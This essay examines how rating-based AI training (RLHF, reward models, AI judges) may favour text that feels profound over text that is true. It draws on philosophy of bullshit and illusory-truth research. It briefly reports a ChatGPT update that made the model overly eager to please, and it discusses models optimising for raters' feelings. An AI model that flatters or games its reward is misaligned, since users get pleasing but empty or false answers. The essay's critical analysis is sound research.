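# Optimizing text for felt insight, and the gap between seeming profound and being true

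## Felt depth, truth, and how AI systems come to be trained on ratings

Felt insight, which psychologists also call the "aha" experience, is the sudden feeling of having understood something. People can have it about a wrong idea as well as a right one, and some texts produce it while saying very little. Such texts have long appeared in sermons, self-help and advertising. They now also matter to developers of AI chatbots, who train their systems partly on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. A person making that judgment may respond to what an answer says or to how it feels to read.

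Suppose someone asks how to sleep better and gets two answers of about the same length.

> Get up at the same time every day, weekends included. Have your last coffee before lunch. Keep the bedroom dark and cool, and if you are still awake after twenty minutes or so, go and read somewhere else until you feel drowsy.

> Sleep is the place where the self sets down its name. We do not fall asleep; we fall toward what the day would not let us be. To rest deeply is to let the night finish your sentence.

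A reader with a stack of such pairs to rate might have fifteen seconds for each. If asked for the more helpful answer, they would probably choose the one that mentions coffee, but it is much less clear which they would choose as more insightful.

### Seeming deep and being true

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, describe the "aha" moment as "a sudden feeling of pleasure and certainty that accompanies a new idea". The certainty is a problem because it comes before any checking. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, reproduce a typical instruction to participants in insight experiments, which describes a solver who is fairly confident of the answer "without having to mentally check it". They call the experience a false insight when the answer is wrong.

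The word "insight" is ambiguous. *How Difficult Was It?*, a paper on how people judge problems after an "aha" moment, separates a cognitive component, the change in how someone represents a problem, from an affective one, the feeling that goes with it. Felt insight refers only to the feeling. Experimenters often produce it with puzzles, such as anagrams or magic tricks that participants have to figure out. Reading an idea that someone else has worked out is somewhat different from solving a puzzle, so these results may not fully apply to readers.

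In the ordinary sense, which is enough here, a statement is true when things are as it describes them, regardless of how readers respond to it.

Substance is narrower than truth, because what a text says must also be specific and informative, and must keep its meaning when restated in plain words. The first answer about sleep can be restated without losing any of its advice: a fixed hour for getting up, no coffee in the afternoon, a dark room, and a way to handle a bad night. The second is harder to restate because it is unclear what it would mean for the night to finish someone's sentence. A charitable reader might take it to mean "relax before bed", but the reader would be supplying that advice.

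Text with fancy wording can still pass the restatement test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models grade text, includes pairs of answers about the benefits of exercise. One answer reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", while its inflated version contains "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The inflated version sounds more learned, but restating it in plain English yields much the same content.

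Another of their pairs does lose substance. "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" gives a reader a mechanism and a named disease. "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being" is broader and entirely true, but most people already knew all of it. Substance comes in degrees, and a text can have little of it without containing any errors.

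How profound a sentence seems varies independently of whether it is true, and examples of each combination are easy to find. How profound typical readers would find each example is a guess.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Strikes many readers as deep** | Stars made the calcium in your bones. | The Chinese word for "crisis" joins "danger" and "opportunity". |
| **Strikes few readers as deep** | The body takes about five hours to clear half the caffeine in a cup of coffee. | Sydney is the capital of Australia. |

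Speechwriters like the line about the Chinese word for "crisis". The word's second character does occur in a word for "opportunity", but in "crisis" it means something nearer to "critical moment". A listener can have a real "aha" experience on hearing the line, even though its etymology is wrong. The sentence about calcium, which is correct, can produce the same experience.

The table has no column for sentences that are neither true nor false, and it does not separate true sentences that inform from true sentences that do not. Both distinctions matter. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false: it describes a definite state of affairs that does not hold, and an atlas settles the matter. "Wherever you go, there you are" is true but trivial. No possible fact could make it otherwise, which is also why nobody learns anything from it. "The night finishes your sentence" is meaningless, at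 least when it stands alone as advice. To call it false, a critic would first have to say how the world would look if it were true, and there seems to be no way to say that. (Philosophers disagree about where exactly meaninglessness begins.)

A fact-checker catches the claim about Sydney but finds no error in the trivial sentence, which is true, or in the meaningless one, which contains nothing to look up. A system that graded answers only by counting factual errors would therefore give the night-and-sentence answer full marks.

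### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only the first kind of training, gave the right name and then continued with unrelated text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of office and stopped.

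Part of that further training is imitation, in which developers show the model many questions with good answers. Someone has to write those answers, though, and for many requests nobody can write down a rule for what "good" means. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key for them, but most people can say which they like better, and comparing two poems is far easier than writing a good one.

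Preference training uses comparisons of this kind. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The steps after the imitation stage are as follows.

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads both and picks one. Some forms offer five or eight grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to one chosen answer and one rejected answer.
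3. Developers fit a reward model to a large collection of these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a modified output, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm alters the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps to keep the text from degenerating.

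When a rater chooses between two answers, the record shows only which one they preferred. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, not a correct one, and both may be wrong. The record also leaves out the rater's reason. If one rater picks the lyrical answer about sleep because it was moving, and another picks it because the other answer looked dull, the reward model gets the same data from both.

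The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the lyrical answer about sleep at 2 and the practical one at 1, the difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that raters will prefer the lyrical answer in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores would give 50, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give about 73, because only the difference matters. A score is therefore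 meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt, and the comparison predicts which answer raters are likely to prefer, not whether either is good.

Fitting runs the calculation backwards. Developers have the choices and want the scores, so they adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison they compute a loss, which training tries to make small:

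$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

With the scores above, a rater who picks the lyrical answer adds a loss of about 0.31, and a rater who picks the practical one adds about 1.31. The practical choice is more surprising, so it changes the scores more. If 73 raters in 100 pick the lyrical answer, the changes cancel out on average when the gap between the scores is close to 1.

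This arithmetic treats disagreement as noise around a single underlying strength, so seventy-three people who love lyrical answers and twenty-seven who cannot stand them produce the same gap in scores as a hundred people who are each mildly inclined towards them. Neither formula includes a term for truth, so the scores reflect whatever raters base their choices on, whether they check the claims or go by feel.

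Developers combine this recipe with other methods. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and Lambert describes how training on such checks has become a large part of the work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, says the company's reward signals cover whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ratings matter most where no automatic check exists, which includes most requests for advice, interpretation or explanation, where an answer can also feel deep.

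### AI judges and proxies

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Lambert says that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while the same judgment from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Some material also needs expert raters. To address this, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting expert ratings for a well-chosen sample and supplementing them with cheap machine ratings.

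An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares texts in place of a person. Unlike a reward model, which learns from past choices and returns a number, an AI judge usually works from written instructions and can give reasons for its verdict. Developers use AI judges to produce training comparisons and to test finished models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists their advantages as large-scale benchmarking, continuous monitoring and quick iteration at low cost, but describes them as imperfect annotators.

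Lambert reprints an influential set of judging instructions from a chat test called MT-Bench, which direct the judge to weigh "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". They list depth alongside accuracy and define neither. Some developers now write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for artifacts to fill an exhibit on ancient mysteries. The rubric makes "a sense of intrigue and mystery" a hard rule, while accurate communication is a principle, which is a softer category. This makes some sense because the curator asked for mystery, but it shows that a developer can write the feeling directly into the score.

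All of these scores are proxies, measurable scores used in place of the quality someone wants. Developers want answers that leave the user better informed or better able to act. Using a rater's choice as a proxy for that assumes, as Lambert puts it, that the preferences of paid labelers in a controlled setting mirror what later users want. The reward model's score in turn stands in for the rater's choice, and an AI judge may stand in for the rater.

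Developers usually justify an AI judge by showing that its scores agree with human ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that the human judgments might not be valid measurements themselves, a problem that agreement cannot fix. If people's ratings of insight mostly record how an answer felt, a judge that matches them perfectly has learned to predict that feeling.

Ratings can still be useful. If answers that feel insightful usually are insightful, training on that feeling will tend to produce real insight too. But does training AI systems on ratings of insight or helpfulness select for the feeling of understanding over actual understanding, and how could anyone tell?

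## What makes a statement empty

Anyone who wants to show that training favours empty text first has to say which texts are empty. The lyrical answer about sleep seemed empty, but a defender could reply that the author meant it sincerely, that it was poetry, or that the critic had missed the point. Philosophers have argued over all of these replies, usually under the heading of "bullshit".

### Indifference to the truth

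The debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, which retells a story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein visiting his friend Fania Pascal after she had her tonsils out. She said she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted, and told her she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurd but revealing. As Wittgenstein saw it, Pascal had offered a description without trying to get it right, which is different from lying, since she did feel bad, and from making a careless mistake. Frankfurt takes this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

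A liar has to pay attention to the facts. To lie about having twenty dollars in his pocket, he needs a belief about what is in there so he can lead the listener away from it. The bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and hides only his lack of interest in whether it is true. Frankfurt considers this concealment essential to bullshit. He therefore exempts the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions on religion or sex to hear how they sound, because nobody there pretends to be stating settled beliefs.

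Bullshit can therefore be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. For example, a student who has not read a novel might write that the hero's mother dies in chapter nine and happen to be right.

Bullshit can also be careful work. Frankfurt points to advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word right. An advertiser who tests forty slogans on a panel and prints the one that moved people most has chosen carefully without considering whether the slogan is true. Preference training resembles this, except that developers usually reward correctness as well.

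On this account, the same paragraph can be bullshit from one writer and honest from another, and a reader with only the paragraph cannot tell which it is.

### Text that nobody can clarify

G. A. Cohen writes in *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002) that he loved Frankfurt's essay but found that it did not fit the academic writing that bothered him. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines bullshit as nonsense or rubbish, and also as trivial or insincere talk. Cohen leaves the second sense to Frankfurt because insincerity depends on the speaker's state of mind. People can produce nonsense with any intentions. An honest reader who believes a passage of bullshit and repeats it is uttering bullshit, even though she cares about the truth.

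Cohen is most interested in the fault he calls "unclarifiable unclarity". A text has it when it is obscure and nobody can make it clear, because any apparent clarification produces something that readers would not recognize as a version of the original. "Relax before bed" is an apparent clarification of this kind for the night sentence. Cohen observes that defenders of Hegel and Heidegger answer the charge of bullshit by trying to explain what the texts mean. Evidence that Hegel cared about truth would not answer that charge.

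Cohen also describes a quick test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown, of adding or removing a "not" and seeing whether the text becomes any more or less plausible. "To rest deeply is not to let the night finish your sentence" sounds about as wise as it does without the "not", but "Do not keep the bedroom dark" sounds like clearly worse advice than "Keep the bedroom dark".

As Cohen states it, though, the test also flags meaningful statements. "The number of trees in Norway is even" is about as plausible as its negation, and everyone understands both. Someone who knows no physics will react the same way to a true statement about neutrinos and to its denial. These sentences differ from the night sentence because somebody can say what would make them true. The test can therefore warn readers that they may not have understood anything yet, but it cannot show that a statement is empty.

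Cohen would call a text bullshit for faults other than obscurity. He mentions arguments with gross defects in logic or evidence, and hopelessly speculative comments, such as the claim that everyone spends much more time thinking about sex than people did a hundred years ago. That claim is clear, but it is hard to see how anyone could know whether it is true.

In a footnote in the paper, the philosopher Michael Otsuka suggests that many academics who write unclarifiable prose are trying to be profound, not obscure. When they write a clear sentence, even they can see that it is not profound. The same happens when someone clarifies one of their obscure sentences. They can safely go on believing that they have said something deep only if the sentence can't be clarified. Writers who keep the sentences that still seem deep to them will therefore tend to end up with obscure ones, and so might an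 automatic process that keeps whatever readers rate as profound.

Frankfurt did not deny that Cohen's kind of bullshit exists, but he had objections, which Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) summarizes. Cohen declines to define "clear", which leaves open what counts as clear and how unclear a text must be to qualify. And an original, complex text may look absurd until scholars work out what it means. This last objection seems the most serious. A critic who calls a text unclarifiable is predicting that every future attempt to clarify it will fail, based only on past failures. That is fairly safe to predict of two lines about sleep that took a few seconds to write, but much less safe for a long book that serious people have found useful.

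### Two readings at once

Some empty sentences are easy to clarify, including what Daniel Dennett calls deepities in *Seven Tools for Thinking*. A deepity seems important, true and profound because it is ambiguous. It has one reading that is true but trivial and another that is false but would be very important if it were true. The listener recognizes some truth in the trivial reading and senses importance in the false one.

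Dennett's example is "Love is just a word". The word "love" is just a word, as is "cheeseburger". Love itself may be an emotion or a relationship, but it is not a word. Quotation marks separate the two readings, and neither is impressive by itself. Quillette's *Deepities and the Politics of Pseudo-Profundity* (2018) analyzes "all politics is identity politics" the same way. The phrase could mean that everybody in politics has some identity, which is true but uninformative, or that every political dispute is fundamentally between identity groups, which would be remarkable but is false.

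A defender might say that the speaker meant some third thing. "Love is just a word" could be short for the claim that English uses one word for several feelings with little in common, which is neither trivial nor obviously false. Dennett answers that the speaker no doubt meant something else, "but they didn't say it". This dismisses the defense a little too quickly, since people often leave things unsaid and listeners fill them in correctly. His answer works when nothing in the surrounding text points to the third reading. If the previous paragraph was about how Greek has several words for love, the third reading is the right one.

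Dennett admits that not every deepity divides neatly into a trivially true reading and a false one. One example he leaves as an exercise comes from Rowan Williams, then archbishop of Canterbury, who described faith as "pure sitting and breathing in the presence of the question mark". A trivially true reading of that is hard to find, so Cohen's account probably fits it better.

### Why readers supply the depth

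Neither Cohen nor Dennett explains why intelligent people admire such sentences. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, observes that readers often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp", and traces this to trust and to the way people interpret one another. If a student cannot make sense of a page by a celebrated thinker, either the page is empty or the student lacks the ability to understand it. A student who trusts the author will favour the second explanation. This is often reasonable, as it is for most people who cannot follow a page of quantum mechanics.

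Sperber argues that when many readers make allowances for an author's obscure passages, the result may be a runaway overappreciation. A student tells a friend that a book is deep, so the friend starts with more trust and makes even more allowance for what is obscure. After a while the author's reputation may rest largely on readers who each deferred to the others. This doesn't show that the book is empty, because a sound but difficult author can gain admirers in the same way.

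A statement can seem profound without being obscure. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen worries about systems of thought that feel too clear. By clarity he means the feeling that goes with understanding but can also occur without it. People don't have time to investigate most questions fully, so they need some signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they rely on their feelings for this, continuing to think when they feel confused and stopping when things feel clear. He presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

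If Nguyen is right, anyone who can fake the feeling of insight can get people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws. He compares the fake to a Potemkin village, where a façade is enough as long as nobody tries to go in. He adds that people who want only to persuade have an advantage over honest inquirers, because they can make their system of thought as satisfying as possible without keeping it accurate.

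The imitation of understanding combines a moment of epiphany, when scattered facts suddenly seem to fit together, with a lasting sense of facility, in which explanations come quickly and easily. Conspiracy theories supply both. Someone who believes that a hidden enemy controls the press and the universities can explain almost any event, including every criticism of the theory. Nguyen quotes a flat-earth filmmaker who told CNN that the universe is "now more manageable".

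His other main example is a university where he once worked, which required teachers to enter test results into a database of learning outcomes. Good scores on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking counted as evidence that the course also taught writing, moral reflection and mathematical reasoning. The database then passed this evidence up to the department and on to the university's "Core Values", such as Community and Engagement. A student can presumably do well on a multiple-choice test without having reflected on anything moral, but people are less likely to question the evidence when every link in the system is easy to follow.

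J. D. Trout argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling of insight, which he calls the sense of understanding, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although both scientists and laypeople use it as a cue. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence, which makes people surer than their accuracy warrants, and to hindsight bias, which makes an answer look obvious once they have heard it. In *Start Making Sense*, he gives the example of miasma theory, which held that foul air causes disease and which satisfied people for a long time.

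According to Nguyen, Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling and judge a theory by how well it predicts. Nguyen thinks this suits science, which can check theories over generations, but offers little help to someone who must soon decide whom to vote for. A rater with fifteen seconds to compare each pair of answers has much the same lack of time.

### Five hard cases

The accounts give different verdicts on the same material. Take these five cases:

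- A program that joins words at random prints "Octopuses have three hearts", which is true.
- A mystic comes back from a month of silence and says, in complete sincerity, "The self is the pause between two bells."
- A Zen teacher asks the traditional koan about the sound of one hand clapping.
- Kant writes that "thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind".
- A nineteenth-century doctor explains cholera by foul air.

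| | Frankfurt: speaker indifferent to truth? | Cohen: impossible to clarify? | Dennett: one trivial reading, one false? | Sperber: could trust supply the depth? | Nguyen and Trout: could it feel settled too soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random true sentence | There is no speaker | No | No | No | Hardly |
| Sincere mystic | No | Probably | No | Yes, among followers | Possibly |
| Koan | No | Yes, but suggestive | No | Yes | No |
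| Kant | No | No | No | Yes | Less likely |
| Foul air | No | No | No | Not needed | Yes |

The random sentence becomes bullshit in Frankfurt's sense if someone copies it into a list of amazing facts without caring whether it is true. Cohen would still not call it bullshit, because he thinks something true cannot be bullshit.

Frankfurt's account does not fault the mystic, who is sincere, but sincerity is weak evidence that a statement has content. Law (2011) says in *Pseudo-profundity* that there are simple recipes for sounding profound, and that the results may convince even the person who uses them. If the mystic has had an experience that no words can capture, as a defender might argue, then the sentence about the bells does not convey it. Cohen advises criticizing the product, "which is visible, and not the process, which is not", so his criticism applies to the sentence and not to the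 mystic's honesty.

The koan is harder for Cohen, because good poems may be unclarifiable too. He considers excusing poems because they are labelled as poetry, but then whether the same words were bullshit would depend on how someone intended them, which he wanted to avoid. He settles instead on exempting texts that are valuable because they suggest things and stimulate thought. This exempts a good deal, since the sentence about the night might also set somebody thinking.

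Nguyen has a better way to separate them. Drawing on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, he defends metaphors and other openly vague language because the difficulty of using them reminds people that they have not finished thinking. Nobody who hears a koan thinks the matter is settled. The lyrical answer about sleep responded to a request for advice, so a reader could easily take it as finished. To see this, we need to know what the user asked, but nothing about the author's mind.

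Kant's line sounds like a slogan, but a teacher can explain that it means knowledge requires both something given by the senses and concepts to sort it with. A first-year student who has not heard this explanation may find the line and its negation equally plausible, so a critic who relied on that student for the negation test would wrongly judge the line empty. Cohen allows that people apply different standards of clarity and that some of them may be wrong.

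The foul-air theory lacks substance only because it is false. The first three accounts correctly do not class it as empty. It named a cause, so people could discover that it was wrong, as John Snow began to do in 1854 when he traced cholera cases in London to a water pump.

### Is ChatGPT's output bullshit?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply Frankfurt's idea to language models. A chatbot that invents a court case is not lying, they argue, because a liar needs a view of the truth. They also reject the word "hallucinating", which suggests a system that normally perceives the world and has misperceived it. They distinguish two kinds of bullshit:

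- Soft bullshit is speech or text that comes about without concern for its truth, and with no intent to mislead anyone about that lack of concern.
- Hard bullshit requires an active attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program cannot care about truth and its makers designed it to produce text that looks like statements of fact. The paper suggests more tentatively that the output may also be hard bullshit, if the program's design is enough to give it intentions.

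*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to the paper, questions whether Frankfurt's category, which is partly moral, suits a language model. Frankfurt's own text gives the objection some support. His bullshitter "misrepresents what he is up to", which requires intentions. Not caring about the truth is also a failing in a person, who is expected to care, but not in a pocket calculator.

The calculator is a problem for the soft sense in particular, because it has no concern for truth and yet its sums are right. If soft bullshit requires only an absence of concern, the label fits the calculator's display as well as an invented court case, and readers can't use it to decide which to trust. Hicks and colleagues could answer that the calculator's designers cared about correct sums, whereas ChatGPT's designers wanted text that looks like statements of fact. But then whether the output is bullshit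 depends on the developers' aims, which are mixed. The charge is more plausible for advice and interpretation than for mathematics, where developers can reward correct answers directly.

We can also describe what a system does without attributing a mind to it or blaming its makers. In a footnote, Nguyen borrows an idea from the philosopher A. W. Eaton, who argues that an artifact's function need not be what its designer intended. If people keep copying a feature because of an effect it has, that effect becomes part of its function. For instance, a university might adopt a metric for bookkeeping, but if the metric spreads because it feels clear, then feeling clear is part of its function. Likewise, if training made a chatbot's lyrical answers more common because raters felt moved by them, then moving people would be part of those answers' function, even if nobody at the company had wanted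 it. Whether training does this is an empirical question that analyzing the word "bullshit" can't answer.

Frankfurt's account is the hardest to apply to a text alone because it depends on the attitude of whoever produced the text. For language models, researchers have tried to substitute a score called the Bullshit Index for that attitude. Sperber's account depends on the author's reputation, which a reader can often look up, but it explains why people admire a text without showing whether the text deserves it. For Nguyen and Trout, the reader's feeling of insight cannot show whether a theory is true, so someone has to check the theory against the world.

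That leaves Cohen's and Dennett's questions, which a rater could ask of an anonymous answer. Can anyone say clearly what this means? If it has two readings, is either both true and worth knowing? A rater using these questions would flag the sentence about the night and "Love is just a word". The rater would still miss the foul-air theory, which needs a fact-checker, and the bland sentence about exercise and well-being, which is clear and has only one reading.

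## Ease of reading as a sign of truth

When readers cannot check a claim, or have no time to, they often judge whether it is true partly by how easy it is to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Clear print, common words, a sensible order of ideas, and having seen the same statement before all increase it.

People have some reason to rely on fluency. Nobody can observe truth directly, but people learn over time that what is easy to process tends to be true, as Hassan and Barber (2021) explain in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. If a statement feels familiar, somebody has probably made it before, and Mikell and Powell (2025) note in *Illusory implications* that communication depends on people mostly trying to say true things. But a statement can also become easier to read for reasons unrelated to its truth, and people notice the ease more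 readily than its cause.

### What repetition does

The best-studied way to make a statement easier to read is to show it twice. People then tend to rate it as truer than a new statement, an effect psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher and colleagues first reported it in 1977, using plausible statements such as the true "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (it is a rodent). Over three sessions, truth ratings of the repeated statements rose each time, by about as much for false statements as for true ones.

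Hassan and Barber's experiment follows the standard procedure, with extra repetitions. In the first session, participants rated how interesting they found 50 obscure trivia statements. Each statement appeared between one and nine times, for four seconds each time. A week later, the same people rated how truthful they found 100 statements, half of them new, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers varied which statements were new for each participant so that unusually plausible statements could not distort the result. The 51 people in the final sample gave repeated statements an average rating of 4.49 and new ones 3.76. In a second experiment, with up to 27 showings, ratings kept rising with repetition, but the largest increase came from seeing a statement a second time.

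This procedure gives no one a reason to believe the repeated statements. Psychologists distinguish sensitivity (how well someone tells true statements from false ones) from response bias (how readily they call any statement true). If repetition raises the ratings of true and false statements equally, it changes response bias but leaves sensitivity roughly the same. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) found in *The illusory certainty* that repetition also makes people more certain of their judgments, whether or not the statement is true. If people stop thinking when things feel clear, as Nguyen hypothesizes, that extra confidence would make them less likely to check.

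*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete estimate of the effect. It combines 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The corrected average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which means people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Researchers usually call an effect of this size small.

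The correction was necessary because the published record is lopsided. Small studies are imprecise, so chance should scatter their results on both sides of the true effect. Ye and colleagues found too few small studies with weak or negative results, which suggests that some researchers ran such studies and never published them. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result. The correction fits a curve to the studies' results according to their precision and estimates what a perfectly precise study would show. It is less reliable when studies differ greatly from one another, as these did. Ye and colleagues also had to estimate missing statistics for many of the effects, though even their most extreme assumptions kept the average between 0.35 and 0.44. They judged that 139 of the 182 studies raised some concern about bias, mostly because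 the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. Ye and colleagues did not preregister their own review either. It would be surprising if the effect turned out not to exist, but its exact size is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of experiment.

| What varied | Condition | Average effect (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
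| Task at first reading | Judge whether the statement is true | 0.10 | 78 |
| | Do an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| | Simply read or listen | 0.47 | 73 |
| Hint at first reading | Statement marked as false | −0.18 | 40 |
| | No hint | 0.43 | 287 |
| | Statement marked as true | 0.70 | 33 |
| Kind of text | News headline | 0.17 | 43 |
| | Ordinary statement | 0.41 | 309 |
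| Truth of the statement | True | 0.46 | 83 |
| | False | 0.33 | 81 |
| | Impossible to verify | 0.31 | 12 |

These averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies, and the differences in the last group could easily be due to chance. The unverifiable statements included opinions and meaningless sentences, so repetition can apparently make a claim seem more true even when nobody could check it, although there were only twelve effects.

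If people judge a statement's truth when they first read it, repeating it later hardly makes it seem truer, though Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. A general warning that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Paid, experienced judges show the same pattern. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, 239 moderators rated false headlines as slightly more accurate when they had seen them before, and the increase was smaller among those who had first rated accuracy instead of interest. Choosing the more insightful of two answers is closer to rating interest than to rating accuracy.

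Strong opinions do not protect people much either. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people who accept climate science some claims that fitted their views and some that went against them. In the larger of two experiments, with 110 such people, seeing a sceptical claim once before raised its rating by about 0.6 points on a six-point scale. Participants still rated claims that matched their views about 0.85 points higher than sceptical ones when both were new, so they were still paying attention to content.

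### Ease, or links in memory?

The usual explanation for the truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer, is fluency. A reader finds the second encounter easier and, without knowing why, takes the ease as a sign that the statement is true. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, tested this by falsely telling some participants that images flashed too briefly to see might be affecting their mood, which gave them another explanation for their feelings. These participants showed a smaller truth effect, as expected if people normally attribute a faint good feeling to the statement itself.

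Unkelbach and Rom proposed a different account, called the referential theory. A statement refers to things already in the reader's memory, and some of those things are more strongly linked than others. "Student" and "teacher" go together for most people, while "sailor" and "secretary" do not. Reading the claim that the capybara is a marsupial for the first time creates or strengthens a link between "capybara" and "marsupial". On the second reading the link is already there, so the claim fits what is in the reader's memory and seems true. Fluency may still play a part, because a well-connected statement is also easier to process.

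The accounts lead to different predictions when a new statement contradicts an old one. Suppose someone who has read the capybara claim now reads that no capybara is a marsupial. The sentence should be easy to read because its words and concepts are familiar. If only ease mattered, it should seem truer than an unrelated new sentence. If the links in memory matter, it should seem less true, because it conflicts with them. Mikell and Powell describe an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which 89 participants responded to such contradictions faster than to new statements but rated them as less true, which fluency alone cannot explain.

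A simpler possibility is that participants believed what they read because nobody had told them the statements might be false. Mikell and Powell addressed this possibility in three preregistered experiments with 1,020 people. They also used pairs of statements that contradict each other only by inference. One participant might read that no US astronaut had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, and later judge whether the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. To see the conflict, a reader has to work out that Columbia was carrying astronauts and that they would have died. Exposure still affected ratings of the implied statements, which Mikell and Powell take as evidence that it changes what people believe and not only how a sentence feels.

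These accounts suggest different worries about polished writing. If ease by itself makes a claim seem true, anything that makes the prose easier to read should make its claims more believable, including clearer type or a better rhythm. If the effect comes mostly from links in memory, a writer gains more by joining ideas that readers already associate, as much self-help and political writing does. Ye and colleagues say that their comparisons cannot decide between the accounts. Experiments that change how a sentence is worded or printed are more useful for deciding, because the reader has not seen the claim before.

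### Rhyme, reversed phrases and clear print

McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming proverbs, such as "Woes unite foes". They wrote two non-rhyming versions of each, in this case "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students each saw one version of every proverb and rated, from 1 to 9, how easy it was to understand and how accurately it described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 for accuracy, against 5.15 and 5.33 for the non-rhyming versions. When asked whether rhyming proverbs describe people more accurately, all sixty students said no, and many looked puzzled by the question.

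A weakness of the experiment is that some of the gap in ratings may come from awkward phrasing rather than the lost rhyme. Twenty students in a pilot study saw no difference in meaning between the versions, but replacing a word in a proverb can spoil more than its rhyme. "Great spenders are bad loaners" is clumsier than "Great spenders are bad lenders", and "A person without reason is a deer being hunted" has lost its rhythm too.

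It is also unclear whether rhyme works by making the proverbs easier, because the students rated all three versions about equally easy to understand. In their follow-up, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh nevertheless proposed that rhyme adds to fluency and that readers mistake this fluency for conviction. The advantage of rhyme shrank when they warned people to keep a proverb's poetic qualities apart from its meaning, so people can apparently discount the sound of a sentence, at least partly, when reminded.

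Blohm, Dera and Willems (2023), in *Rhyme as reason*, tracked eye movements to look for signs that rhyme makes reading easier. Their 54 participants read 48 couplets of Dutch verse, either in the original or with the first rhyme word replaced by a synonym, and rated how meaningful each one was. They rated the rhyming couplets as more meaningful, a judgment closer to felt depth than the accuracy ratings McGlone and Tofighbakhsh used. Rhyme did not speed up reading in general, but differences in the time readers spent on the rhyme words accounted for about 11% of the variation in how much more meaningful the rhyme made a couplet seem. Ease may therefore explain part of the effect, but most of it remains unexplained.

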